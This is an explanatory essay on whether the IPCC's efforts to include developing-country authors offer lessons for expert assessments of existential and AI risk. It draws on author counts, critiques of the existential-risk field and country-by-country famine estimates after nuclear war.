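# Whether climate assessment's lessons on inclusion apply to existential and AI risk

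## Why would anyone copy climate assessment to study existential and AI risk?

A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research, written by a group of experts to inform policy. Assessments exist for biodiversity, ozone depletion and fresh water, but the best known come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body whose volunteer authors assess climate research in cycles of five to seven years. Over three decades, the IPCC has included many more authors from developing countries in its reports. Some people now want assessments of artificial intelligence, and of threats to human survival more generally, to do the same.

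Whether to copy climate assessment depends on what an assessment is for. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define one as a formal effort to gather selected knowledge and make it public in a form that decision makers can use. Being public distinguishes an assessment from the advice an expert gives a minister in private. That distinction becomes awkward when some of the evidence is secret.

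### How the IPCC makes a report

Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments. According to the IPCC, their delegates meet in plenary at least once a year and decide by consensus on the budget, the procedures, and the scope and outline of each report. They also elect the Chair and the Bureau, a committee of experts that oversees the work. Three working groups cover the physical science of climate; impacts, adaptation and vulnerability; and ways of limiting climate change.

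Unpaid experts, rather than governments, write the reports. Governments and some observer organisations nominate the experts, and the Bureau chooses among the nominees. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the IPCC (2025) received 3,771 nominations and appointed 664 people from 111 countries, just over half of them from developing countries and economies in transition.

Each report then goes through successive drafts. Outside experts comment on the first, and the IPCC (2024) encourages every interested expert to take part. For the fifth assessment, reviewers only had to declare their own expertise. Experts and governments comment on the second draft, which comes with an early version of the Summary for Policymakers. Ouranos' *Understanding the IPCC* (2026) explains that governments comment on the summary again in a final round. For the physical-science part of the sixth assessment,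 the IPCC counted 234 authors, 14,000 publications, 1,891 individual reviewers, 47 reviewing governments and some 78,000 comments over three rounds.

The summary gets the closest political scrutiny. Delegates approve it line by line, by consensus, in consultation with the authors. They don't do this for the long chapters it summarizes, although the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* says they also adopt the longer text of the Synthesis Report, which draws together the work of the three working groups, section by section. Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, likened the approval sessions to "a fox-trot performed by a drunken couple". Small island states press for tougher language on risk, and oil producers press for more stress on uncertainty. Developing countries want the text to focus on past emissions, which came mostly from rich countries, while rich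 countries prefer to discuss future ones. Agrawala, who had worked as an analyst for the second working group, thought none of these emphases was more scientifically defensible than the others.

Governments were let so far in because an earlier body had kept them out. In 1985 a workshop of scientists at Villach, in Austria, agreed that the next century would probably bring warming greater than any in human history. Most participants came from developed countries, and all spoke only for themselves. The following year the two UN agencies and a scientific council set up an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, with six eminent members, no money and no duty to report to any government. Policymakers barely knew what it was doing. The US Department of Energy objected to the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it.

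American agencies disagreed about climate policy, and in Agrawala's account they settled on an "intergovernmental mechanism" as a compromise. It gave opponents of action more time and helped supporters of a treaty prepare for one. Jean Ripert, who chaired the treaty negotiations, later credited the arrangement with educating many officials about the problem and making them more ready to negotiate. But many readers regard the summaries as political bargains, which has at times damaged their credibility.

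Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chairman, recalls in *Key issues during the first decade of IPCC Activities* (Bolin, 2020) that scientists broadly accepted the first report on the physical science, while the group on response strategies suffered because it had to handle technical information and political judgement at the same time. He concluded that the two needed to be clearly separated. Separating them would be harder in an assessment of AI risk than it was for the physical-science group, because much of the assessment's subject is what people and companies will choose to build.

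### The risks, and the people who study them

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Global catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers any risk of serious worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. Some definitions of it set a threshold, such as the death of a tenth of the world's population, and most would count the Black Death as a global catastrophe. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

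A small academic field has studied existential risk since the early 2000s. Two of its own researchers, Cremer and Kemp, who worked at centres in Oxford and Cambridge, criticised it as too narrow in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They begin with the field's values, arguing that its founding texts combine three beliefs that few people hold together: transhumanism, which sees value in humans becoming something more than human; total utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total well-being they produce; and strong longtermism, which holds that effects in the far future should often decide what people do now.

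These beliefs shape how the field defines existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers founded the field, includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology belongs in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Most people would probably find this odd. Cremer and Kemp argue that such a definition also determines which dangers researchers look for and which remedies they recommend. They observe, for example, that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a prominent book in the field, ranks AI as the largest risk of the next hundred years but recommends research on making it safe over delaying or stopping its development.

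A more concrete complaint is that people in the field have similar backgrounds. Most of them work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and a few very rich donors supply much of the field's money. Cremer and Kemp estimated in December 2021 that the foundation Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, including some that are not existential. Analytic moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels, although the subject needs other disciplines too. In the 2024 book version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp add that the dominant approach fits the interests of elites who contribute to the risk.

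Cremer and Kemp do not count existential risk researchers by nationality, sex or training. The figures they offer describe neighbouring groups. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of a transhumanist association drew 760 responses, 90 per cent of them from men. Their claim about geography is easy to check from the locations of the main centres. Their claims about class, religion and ethnicity are plausible but rest largely on their knowledge of their own field.

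The field's defenders have several replies, and Cremer and Kemp concede parts of some of them. They grant that a rare moral view is not necessarily mistaken, that many academic disciplines are also unrepresentative, and that most people would agree extinction is worth avoiding. A panel of Oxford philosophers and a panel drawn from sixty countries might therefore both list asteroids and nuclear war, and disagree only about what else counts as a ruined future. Surveys give the defenders some support because they find overlap between lay intuitions and the field's arguments, but the results depend heavily on how researchers frame the questions.

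Another reply is that these scholars are exploring ideas, and governments make the decisions. Cremer and Kemp point to the field's influence in response. A report by the UN Secretary-General used its vocabulary, a British prime minister cited Ord, and a dedicated think tank brought its advice to the UK government. Their argument seems stronger, because a group that writes for ministers has become part of how policy gets made, and it is fair to ask who belongs to it.

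Some effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement close to the field, object on different grounds. They say that if consensus or other democratic methods governed funding, donors could no longer make the speculative bets that help them discover neglected problems. This is a serious objection to democratic grant-making, but it has less force against a broad assessment panel, which reviews research after it is done. It also shows a limit of such panels, which cannot review studies that researchers in a narrow field never ran.

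Cremer and Kemp cite the IPCC for its method, which breaks risk down into hazard, exposure, vulnerability and the dangers of the response. They do not ask for an IPCC of existential risk, and they look to surveys, citizens' assemblies and a more varied field to make the study of existential risk more democratic.

### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

People who work on AI have borrowed explicitly from climate assessment. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four possible international bodies. One, a Commission on Frontier AI, would be modeled partly on the IPCC and would convene experts to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI. Their two main reasons were that experts disagreed deeply, even over whether AI could cause extinction, and that some dangers might call for international action before any harm appeared.

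They saw both benefits and drawbacks in broad geographic representation. Ideally, they wrote, the commission's main decision-making bodies would be geographically representative, while scientific experts would predominate in its working groups. This is close to the IPCC's structure, in which governments sit in the plenary and scientists write the chapters. But they warned that representation "may trade off against" the commission's ability to overcome scientific challenges and reach meaningful consensus. Climate assessors could draw on 14,000 papers for a single volume, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce in 2023. If states nominated the experts, as they do for the IPCC, there would be no mature discipline to help keep the experts' judgments independent of their governments' interests. They also thought smaller, less formal advisory panels might work better because the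 field was moving so fast.

The warning deserves weight, but it is an expectation, and Ho and colleagues cite no assessment that broad membership slowed or spoiled. Their own division of labour also suggests that any problems would arise in the governing plenary, since including a wide range of countries there need not dilute the expertise of a small drafting team. The paper's eleven authors list only British, American and Canadian institutions. One author list is weak evidence about a field, but it fits the pattern that Cremer and Kemp describe.

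A later proposal would have a research conference lead instead of governments. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) separates three tasks: producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a scientific consensus about it. Bommasani argues that AI lacks a suitable venue for the third task and that NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, should provide one. The proposal adopts several practices from the IPCC. Nominations would be open, and selection would weigh expertise together with balance of geography, gender, institution and discipline. Authors would seek reasoned agreement without voting, and would use fixed terms for degrees of likelihood where they could not agree.

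Inclusion here means that scientists can easily take part. More than 16,000 people from around the world attended NeurIPS in person in 2024, and online participation could help those who have visa problems. This demands much less than giving every region seats. An open conference will still draw most heavily from places that already have many AI researchers and the money to send them. Bommasani also acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, and proposes managing this much as the conference already manages conflicts of interest in paper review.

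Two efforts have since put the idea into practice. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley summit. The UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN AI Panel in February 2026. Bommasani notes that the IPCC inspired the UN panel.

### What a wider panel is supposed to achieve

Ho and colleagues define inclusion differently from Bommasani, and neither fully explains what it is supposed to accomplish. Inclusion can serve at least four purposes, which place different demands on the people a panel invites.

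In climate assessment, the pressing concern at the start was trust, and the uptake that depends on it. Soon after becoming chair of the IPCC, Bolin told a colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, "simply do not trust assessments in which their scientists and policymakers have not participated", and asked whether global credibility did not demand global representation. Agrawala takes the remark from a 1991 article by the climatologist Stephen Schneider. According to Pearce and Mahony (2023), a number of developing countries feared that Western dominance of climate science would let Western countries dictate the terms of the debate. *Science as Power in International Environmental Negotiations*, a paper from Harvard's Kennedy School, reports that many developing-country experts rejected the claim that such assessments represented "international science".

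Clark and colleagues call the missing quality legitimacy, the belief that a process was fair and took account of one's concerns. They distinguish it from credibility (whether the science is sound) and salience (whether it bears on one's decisions). In their case studies, an assessment seemed to need a minimum level of all three to have any influence, and procedures meant to raise one often lowered another. They also came to think that influence came less from the printed report than from the long contact around it between scientists, officials and others, so people who were never part of that contact miss most of the benefit.

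But Bolin's remark does not always hold. The same book describes air-pollution assessments that focused on Europe and North America yet significantly influenced global negotiations over persistent organic pollutants. Attendance is also not always enough, because a delegate who cannot judge the science, the likely impacts and the possible responses can only take the other experts' word. An early committee on developing countries held that full participation includes building each country's own competence to make these judgments, according to the IPCC's online summary (2018).

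A panel may also lack evidence. Agrawala found that the IPCC's second assessment, finished in 1995, sorely lacked information on climate impacts in developing countries and on what those countries could feasibly do about them. Its authors often drew global generalisations from data that over-sampled a few developed countries. An IPCC task force had already warned that experts from developing countries might not appear in the open literature, so organisers would have to ask governments for their names. If a hydrologist knows the unpublished flood records of a river basin in Mozambique, for example, a panellist from elsewhere can't supply that knowledge, however clever or fair-minded they are.

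To argue that diversity can improve judgement, Cremer and Kemp rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed in theory and in simulations that a diverse group of problem solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. The relevant diversity is in how people think, which may come from nationality, discipline, politics or religion. An engineer, a historian and an anthropologist from one city could differ more in their reasoning than three machine-learning researchers from three continents who trained in the same department.

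Another reason is fairness to the people exposed to the risk. Cremer and Kemp hold that those who will bear a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it, and Ho and colleagues observe that states will inevitably feel the effects of AI that other countries develop. Climate assessment offers a clear example of what can go wrong. A chapter for the second assessment valued a human life at $1.5 million in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and at $150,000 in the developing world. In July 1995 the plenary refused to approve the working group's report. Agrawala blames weak supervision of how the chapter's authors handled reviewers' criticisms. Whatever the cause, delegates could see what was objectionable about those figures without regional data, but they needed the standing to refuse.

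Only one of these purposes, supplying missing evidence, plainly requires local knowledge. Local knowledge can help with the others, since a delegate who knows a country well will probably argue better on its behalf. But trust depends mainly on taking part in a process that looks fair, judgement depends mainly on varied ways of reasoning, and fairness depends mainly on having a voice. Showing that no region has special expertise in human extinction therefore rebuts only one of the four arguments for a broad panel.

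Four differences between the subjects might still prevent climate assessment's lessons on inclusion from applying to existential and AI risk. Climate change leaves records in particular fields, coasts and rivers, whereas an existential catastrophe would reach everywhere, and there may be no regional evidence about it to collect. It would also be unprecedented, so it is hard to check whether a more varied panel judges it any better. Knowledge of frontier AI sits largely in a few companies and countries, so a panel with members from every region might include many people who have never examined a frontier model from the inside. And some of the evidence is secret or could help someone cause harm if published, while the IPCC assumes that every reviewer can read what the authors have read.

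## What did climate assessment do to widen participation, and how well did it work?

When the IPCC began trying to include more countries, few of its authors worked in the Global South, a rough label for lower-income countries. *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades* (Tandon, 2023) found that they made up only 11 per cent of the around 100 people who wrote the first assessment, published in 1990. That same year, the IPCC's committee on developing countries reported that these countries lacked information, good communications, trained people, money and effective institutions. The committee disbanded at the end of the first assessment cycle. When Tandon, a journalist at the climate website Carbon Brief, interviewed IPCC authors more than thirty years later, many of them described the same problems.

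### Rules and resources

In 1993 the IPCC changed its procedures so that every chapter should have at least one lead author from a developing country, with financial support for at least one. Under the current wording (IPCC, 2013), the lead authors of a chapter, a report or its summary should include "at least one and normally two or more" from developing countries. Slade, Pathak and colleagues (2024) describe how practice developed after 1993 in *Back to basics for the IPCC*. During the sixth assessment, they all worked in the technical support units, the small offices that coordinate the writing for each working group.

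This minimum is low, since two authors would make up 13 per cent of a chapter team of fifteen. The rule is also loose, because a team need only "aim to reflect" a range of regions, along with a range of expertise, a mix of newcomers and veterans, and gender balance. Ko Barrett, a vice-chair during the sixth assessment, told Tandon that the IPCC has no quota for nationality and that expertise comes first. But the Bureau must report to governments on how far it met these aims. According to Slade and colleagues, the working aim has risen well above the written minimum, to an even split between authors from developed and developing countries. The 2019 special report on climate change and land was the first in which developing-country authors were a majority.

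Two co-chairs lead each working group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Their resources are unequal, because in practice the developed country's government hosts and pays for the technical support unit. In the sixth assessment, though, some support staff worked alongside the developing-country co-chairs.

To become an author, a scientist usually applies through a national focal point, often a ministry, which forwards applications to the IPCC. Some focal points advertise widely and forward the CVs they receive, while others choose among the applicants. Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, told Tandon that in some countries an applicant has to be "friendly" to the government. Many countries nominate nobody. Scientists can also apply through observer organisations. One African author of the sixth assessment applied through an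 international one after never hearing back from the national focal point.

The IPCC's Trust Fund, which depends on voluntary contributions, covers travel for government delegates and for authors from developing countries. According to IPCC (2025), each journey costs 4,000 Swiss francs, and the fund covers 120 journeys per plenary session, or one delegate per eligible country. One delegate cannot attend the plenary and a side meeting at the same time, but funding a second from each country would double the cost to 960,000 francs a session. At the October 2025 session in Lima, the IPCC's *Gender Action Team* (2026) counted 39 participants from Africa and 115 from Europe.

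Under its rules, the IPCC should also make every effort to find authors from the region for chapters on particular regions, though it should include outsiders with essential knowledge. Expert review of a draft normally lasts eight weeks. The working groups must look for reviewers from a range of regions, and the IPCC later publishes the comments with the authors' replies. Reviewing takes far less time than writing a chapter, so many more people can do it. But reviewers have less power than authors, who decide how to answer each comment.

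Training came much later, during the sixth assessment. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, co-chair of the working group on physical science, noticed that people who had grown up in Europe or the United States spoke freely in meetings, while colleagues from some other cultures waited to be invited to speak. She hired a company to train the authors in working together. Slade and colleagues report some success, but add that authors are still far from participating on equal terms. For the seventh assessment, the IPCC signed a three-year contract with the consultancy EY to train authors, Bureau members and staff.

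The IPCC is also bringing in people earlier in their careers. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *Global Climate Excellence*, 57 young researchers from developing countries and economies in transition (mostly former communist states) have joined the seventh assessment as chapter scientists, who mainly give technical and organisational help. The role gives them useful experience but less recognition than authorship. In the sixth assessment, some chapter scientists did as much scientific work as lead authors, but the IPCC generally did not list them as authors.

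### Counting the authors

Tandon counted chapter coordinators, lead authors and review editors by the country where they worked. The count excludes the hundreds of contributing authors who supply shorter pieces of text or specific expertise. The Global South's share rose from 11 per cent in the first assessment to 38 per cent in the sixth, and the number of countries represented rose from about 20 to 87. The early figures are less reliable because the IPCC's secretariat kept no proper records at the time.

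The result also depends slightly on how countries are divided between North and South. In 2023 Tandon placed all of Asia in the South, including Japan, and all of Oceania in the North, including poor Pacific islands. *IPCC's special report on cities is its first with majority-women authorship team* (Tandon, 2025) moved Japan to the North and the islands to the South. This changed the share for the first assessment to 10 per cent and left the share for the sixth at 38 per cent.

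Counting authors by citizenship rather than institution makes a larger difference for the seventh assessment. Tandon (2025), in *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south*, found that 280 authors, 42 per cent of the total, are at institutions in the Global South, while 50 per cent are citizens of countries there. The IPCC puts the share from developing countries and economies in transition at 51 per cent, up from 44 per cent in the sixth assessment and 37 per cent in the fifth. That category differs slightly from the Global South because it can include parts of Europe.

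Counting authors by citizenship can give a different result from counting them by institution. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst and lead author of the sixth assessment, was born in Algeria, holds French and Algerian citizenship, and works in Paris. The French focal point warned that competition for French nominations would be extremely tough, and supported an application through Algeria instead. Saheb therefore counts towards the Global South by citizenship and towards the North by institution. In the seventh assessment, 28 of the 59 authors at British institutions are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Authors can also move to institutions in the Global South, and only five of the 13 authors at Saudi institutions are Saudi citizens.

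Tandon found about 70 authors at African institutions and more than 200 at European ones. The IPCC gives a higher figure for Africa, 15.7 per cent of the 664 authors, or about 104 people. Most of the extra thirty or so are probably Africans who work on other continents.

Whether it is better to count authors by citizenship or by residence depends on what inclusion is for. A government that wants its own citizens on the panel may care little where they live. But a Kenyan at a British university has that university's library and salary, and is less likely to pass on what they learn to colleagues in Nairobi. In its draft recommendations, an IPCC expert meeting on diversity, held in Geneva in September 2025, asked the Bureau to consider whether choosing authors by residence would serve diversity better than choosing them by citizenship. It also warned that the current travel support rules may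 send some of the Trust Fund's money to institutions in rich countries.

Progress within the Global South has also been uneven. Tandon's 2023 table adds up author entries across six assessments and five special reports. China, India and Brazil together have 423, while all of Africa has about 300. The United States has 699, and Mozambique has two. In the wider recount of February 2025, Tandon found that the Global South, with 84 per cent of the world's population, had supplied 31 per cent of IPCC contributions.

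The Carnegie Endowment (2023) is unconvinced that a shortage of climate experts explains Africa's low share, and has built a database of more than 170 Africa-based organisations that work on climate-related issues. The database shows that there are experts to invite, but not how many of them have the publication record that the Bureau looks for. Izidine Pinto, a lead author from Mozambique, told Tandon that African scientists are less likely to publish high-quality peer-reviewed work, and that this makes it harder for them to be chosen.

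It is hard to say how much of the overall rise the IPCC's rules caused. The North's share fell mainly because the American share dropped, from almost 30 per cent of authors in the first assessment to around 10 per cent in the sixth. Some developing countries were also building up their own climate research. Emilio La Rovere, a Brazilian who worked on the second, third and fourth assessments, used to joke that climate change was a hobby, because no Brazilian body would fund the work. As these countries trained more climate scientists, they would probably have supplied more authors under any rules. But a minimum of one or two authors per chapter cannot alone explain a share of 38 per cent, so the more ambitious informal aim probably mattered more than the written rule.

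### Did the new authors have influence?

Author counts measure representation (who sits on a panel) but not influence (whether those people shape what it says). Standring and Rolf Lidskog found in *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?* (2021) that author teams had become more diverse, but that diversity among senior authors had only partly kept pace.

Many of the obstacles Slade and colleagues describe are mundane. Authors wrote in a language that was not their own and joined calls across awkward time zones. Some lived in countries where they could not use Google Docs, and some lacked reliable electricity or internet. The Trust Fund's travel itineraries were occasionally so long and tiring that people could not take part in the meeting.

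Access to research was a particular failure. The IPCC arranged for authors from the Global South to use the UN Environment Programme's library, but they had to send requests to librarians and wait because they could not search it themselves. The library often lacked the papers they needed. Some then relied on co-authors in richer countries to send them copies, which put them in a weak position to disagree with those co-authors about the evidence.

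Slade and colleagues took part in every plenary of the sixth cycle and helped to produce seven reports, so they saw many more chapter teams than a typical author did. They also report that a minority of authors contributed little after their appointment, and that the Bureaus seldom removed them, partly because governments might complain that a team had become unbalanced. Colleagues and would-be authors from every region lost out as a result. The paper does not say that the inactive authors were usually from developing countries, and it mentions illness, war and unhelpful employers among the causes. Still, this account gives some support to critics who say that regional balance makes a panel harder to manage.

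The closest thing to a measurement of influence is a survey that an IPCC task group on gender sent to 1,520 contributors. Of the 533 who replied, 65 per cent agreed that people from developing countries were able to contribute fully, and 76 per cent agreed that people with poor English were treated respectfully. The most common barrier to taking part was lack of time, which 55 per cent mentioned. Problems with computers or research materials were mentioned by 31 per cent, as was inadequate financial support from their home country. These figures call for some caution because almost two-thirds of those contacted did not reply, and only 9 per cent of those who did were from Africa. The survey was also mainly about gender and was not designed to compare North and South.

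Other evidence comes from authors' accounts of their own experience. The Intercept (2022) reported that Saheb was stunned by the IPCC's treatment of researchers from the Global South. Caretta and Maharaj (2024), in *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*, drew on their work for the sixth assessment to discuss how the IPCC could improve the diversity of its authors and the inclusion of different disciplines.

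Shobha Maharaj then led 21 current and former IPCC authors, from about 20 countries, in writing *Adverse Climate* (2025), a preprint of first-hand accounts, mostly from the working group on impacts and adaptation. The writers describe barriers for authors from the Global South, people of colour, women, early-career scientists, people outside universities and those whose first language is not English. They also argue that a "meritocracy myth" lets privileged scientists take credit while ignoring their advantages, and that assessments often accept other forms of knowledge only when Western scientific methods have verified them.

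Maharaj and the other writers say they want to strengthen the IPCC. In *FAQs* about the preprint, they say the same problems are widespread in science, and they credit the IPCC with new funding for Global South authors and wider access to journals in the seventh assessment. Several of them are lead authors on that assessment. They worry that the 51 per cent figure will make people complacent, and that training will achieve little without an independent ombudsperson, fairer access to resources and more transparent author selection.

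Accounts like these are good evidence that something happened and how. If an author says that colleagues dismissed a point because of the author's accent, the IPCC has a problem to look into, whatever the average author experienced. But the accounts cannot show how common the problem is. People with bad experiences have more reason to write about them, and people who gave up early may never write at all. The accounts also overlap, since Maharaj co-wrote both papers and Saheb spoke to both Tandon and The Intercept.

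On practical obstacles such as language and access to research, the authors' accounts agree with those of the former support staff and with the survey, so they are hard to dismiss. The broader argument about Western science and other forms of knowledge has less independent support. None of these sources shows that the reports would have reached different conclusions if everyone had been able to contribute equally. Researchers could investigate this using the drafts, review comments and authors' replies that the IPCC publishes, for example by tracing how often comments from reviewers in poorer countries led to changes in the text. Without such work, the evidence that influence lagged behind representation comes mainly from participants' own reports.

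### The research they had to work with

Even a confident author with a good library can assess only the studies that exist. In *Machine-learning-based evidence and attribution mapping of 100,000 climate impact studies*, Callaghan and colleagues (2021) used a language model to find and classify research on observed climate impacts, then compared the places studied with the places where human activity had changed temperature or rainfall. Strong evidence for impacts that might be attributable to human activity was twice as common in high-income countries as in low-income ones. A little-studied place may be suffering as much as a well-studied one, but assessment authors will have less evidence to report about it.

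Language narrows the evidence further. Saheb told Tandon that authors may officially cite work in any UN language, but that in practice everything is in English. The IPCC's procedures allow unpublished material if the authors can justify its use and the reviewers can see it. This could help an author who knows of an unpublished local study, but they would still have to obtain it and persuade the rest of the chapter team that it is reliable. Participants at the Geneva meeting asked for guidance on including more research in other languages and more work from under-represented regions.

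The IPCC appoints new authors for each cycle, but a body of research takes much longer to build because it needs measuring instruments, doctoral students and steady grants, none of which an assessment panel controls. A panel can therefore change its authors much faster than it can change the literature they assess. Even so, Masson-Delmotte thinks a diverse team makes a sharper assessment, even in the physics of climate, partly because its members are more aware of how much of the regional literature they do not know.

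### Money and time

Wider participation depends on a fund that is now shrinking. In 2025 the Trust Fund spent 6.9 million Swiss francs and received 3.8 million. IPCC (2026) projects that if contributions stay at that level and spending goes ahead as planned, the fund will be empty by the end of 2028, before the seventh assessment is finished. Holding every meeting online from 2027, along with other severe cuts, would keep it solvent. But this would end the paid travel that lets developing-country authors meet their colleagues, and leave them dependent on their internet connections. Slade and colleagues consider in-person meetings vital, but they also want the fund to pay for equipment and software, noting that a year of broadband and software can cost less than one flight.

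The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, is less worried. He says in Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* that the money should last until the current cycle ends in 2029, although the worst scenarios carry some risk. The fund had lost roughly 30 per cent of its value in recent years because the United States had stopped contributing and other countries' support was uneven. Around the time of the 2026 Bonn climate meetings, the Pacific news service PINA quoted an IPCC official as saying that only 19 per cent of that year's budget had arrived.

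The Trust Fund pays for travel but not for the months of work between trips. Debra Roberts, a South African who co-chaired the working group on impacts, told Tandon that participation fell during the long sixth cycle, especially among the authors under the most pressure and with the fewest resources. Many of them were from the Global South, where universities were often less able or willing to release people from other duties. Some had employers who saw little value in IPCC work.

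Governments also disagree about the schedule. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reported that many at the Lima session wanted the three main reports ready for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to examine the drafts. Both groups said they wanted to strengthen the inclusion of developing countries, but they could not agree on a timetable.

The IPCC took about thirty years to raise the share of its authors from the Global South from about one in ten to about four in ten. Another assessment that followed its example could probably do this faster, since it could aim for balance from its first appointments. Giving the new members equal influence would take longer and cost more, because they would need direct access to the research, help with working in English, reliable equipment and employers willing to give them time. The IPCC is still trying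 to provide this support.

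## If a catastrophe would be global, is there any regional expertise to include?

The IPCC tries to find local authors for chapters on particular regions because they can draw on local evidence. When a river floods in Bangladesh, for example, people there can measure how high the water rose, count the ruined fields and ask families how they coped. There is no comparable evidence about human extinction, because it has never happened and nobody would be left to record it if it did.

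People who doubt that climate assessment's lessons transfer can go further and argue that much of what researchers need to know about existential risks is the same everywhere. Soot absorbs sunlight the same way over Lagos and Leeds, and an AI model works the same way on a server in either city. On this view, a panel that reserves a seat for West Africa in the hope of regional evidence about extinction will not get any, and it may turn away a specialist in soot or machine learning to make room. Supporters of a broad panel could still cite trust and fairness, but they could no longer promise that it would know more.

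This objection is convincing if extinction is a single event with a single cause, but Cremer and Kemp use a method from the IPCC that divides a risk into four parts. The hazard is whatever does the harm, such as flood water. Exposure means the people and things in its path, and vulnerability means how badly it would harm them. A family in a brick house may be as exposed to a flood as the neighbours in a mud-walled hut, but less vulnerable. The response is what people do about the danger, and it can make matters worse, as when an engineer opens a dam at the wrong moment.

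All of these can differ from place to place, but that alone does not prove that a panel needs local members, because outsiders can look up many local facts. For example, Sylhet and Seville have very different rainfall, and anyone with an internet connection can compare them. A local expert adds evidence only by knowing something that outsiders do not know or would misread.

For some disasters, local expertise would be irrelevant. If an asteroid were big enough to boil the oceans, Peru's grain stores would not help anyone there survive. But in many other disasters, much of the death toll would come from hunger, disease and the failure of basic services. To show that one of these would cause extinction, researchers must show that people would die even in the places that fared best, which requires detailed knowledge of those places.

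### Who would starve after a nuclear war?

Nuclear war is a useful test because scientists have modelled its effects country by country. Burning cities could send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would absorb sunlight, the ground below would cool, and crops would fail. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* describes estimates of how much food would be left, made by a team that included Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers University.

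The team put six amounts of soot into a climate model. They used the changes in temperature, sunlight and rainfall to drive a model of four major crops (maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat), and the changes in the oceans to drive a model of fisheries. They calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year after the war, by which time people would have eaten the stored food. India and Pakistan fight each other in the five smaller scenarios, and the United States and its allies fight Russia in the largest.

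| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 | 5,341 |

The last column gives the number of people who would starve if everyone else received just enough food to live on, countries stopped trading food, and people ate half the grain that now goes to livestock. It is based on a population of 6.7 billion, the 2010 total for the countries studied.

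These totals combine very different results for individual countries. With 27 million tonnes of soot, and the same assumptions about trade and livestock, the food available would fall by 81 per cent in Russia, 60 per cent in China and 33 per cent in the United States. It would rise by 3 per cent in India and 22 per cent in Pakistan, even though they had fought the war. The results differ because cooling does most harm to farming in the middle and high latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. The figures leave out bomb damage, radioactive contamination and broken supply chains, so they do not show that Pakistanis would eat well.

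In the largest war, fewer than a quarter of the people in most countries would survive the second year. Australia is an exception because, without trade, its people would get almost half their calories from wheat, and in the model the cooler weather does little harm to Australia's spring wheat or even helps it. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. The team said both countries would probably receive refugees from Asia and elsewhere.

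Exposure and vulnerability therefore vary greatly even in a disaster that reaches every continent. But this supports including regional authors less than it first appears to, because a fairly small group of researchers, most of them in the United States and Europe, produced estimates for the whole world from climate models and the UN's food statistics without needing a colleague in every country.

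The team needed better information about what happens inside countries. The UN's statistics are national, and the team warned that infrastructure, the economy and government policy could create large differences within a country. An agricultural economist in Nigeria might know which cities depend on imported wheat, which roads carry it and which households could fall back on millet. Some of this information is in print, but much of it probably isn't, or at least not where a climate modeller would think to look.

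How people respond makes an even larger difference. With 47 million tonnes of soot, about 2.5 billion people starve under the assumptions in the table. If people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across the world, the same poor harvests could feed everyone. The number of deaths therefore depends on what governments, farmers and traders do, which a climate model cannot predict.

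The assumption that all food trade would stop therefore matters a great deal, especially for countries in Africa and the Middle East that rely on imports. It is plausible, since governments would want to feed their own people first, but some exporters might keep supplying allies or neighbours. According to Scientific American, Xia acknowledged that the study rests on many assumptions and simplifications about how the global food system would react. The team also left out some factors that could save lives, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and edible seaweed, and others that could cause more deaths, such as shortages of fuel and fertiliser. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, a white paper from a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, warns that even a limited nuclear exchange could make water, power and financial systems fail far from any explosion.

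Scientists disagree most sharply about the hazard. Ross (2025) explains in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally found that a nuclear war would probably cause severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have generally doubted it. Ross thinks the laboratories' interests have influenced their scientists' judgement, and criticises them for not working with their civilian colleagues. But he accepts that many of the uncertainties they point to are real.

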